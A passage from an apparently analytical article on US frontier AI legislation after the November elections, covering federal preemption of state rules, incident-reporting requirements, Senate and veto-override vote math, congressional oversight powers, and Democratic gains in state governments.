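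A federal floor creates uncertainty because someone has to decide which laws are stronger. Suppose a state gave developers 15 days to report an incident, longer than the federal law allowed, but counted many near misses that the federal law ignored. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, a developer would have to follow the federal deadline and the state's definition of an incident. If they compared whole laws, one would displace the other, and nobody could be sure which until the case was over.

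### What the elections changed

The November elections gave Democrats control of the committees that will handle these bills. Trahan will need to introduce her version of the FRONTIER Act in the new Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be in the House. Crowell & Moring reports that his federal agenda includes independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, if Democrats hold 259 House seats, 31 House Republicans. Some Republicans have shown interest. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats, and the FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors besides Obernolte. But an override would require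 Republicans to vote against a president of their own party, which is a much bigger step than sponsoring a bill he hasn't yet opposed.

The most likely law is therefore one that Trump would sign. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, says disclosure and third-party audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. Mandatory incident reports may have the best chance, since Trump's AI czar, Jay Clayton, is considering them. Preemption is the obvious concession for Democrats to offer, but the two sides want opposite versions of it. A federal minimum standard would give the White House little, because California and New York could still set stricter rules. With full preemption, Trahan would lose the allies she won back in November.

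Congress can also act without the president's signature. Its committees can subpoena developers' documents and question executives under oath, and Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with them. These investigations could reveal what a company knew before an incident, though no committee can order a company to withdraw a model.

The elections may change state law sooner than federal law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took six governorships, for a total of 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. These officials can pass and enforce frontier AI rules in 2027 while Congress is still negotiating. Each new state law would give companies another reason to want a federal one.
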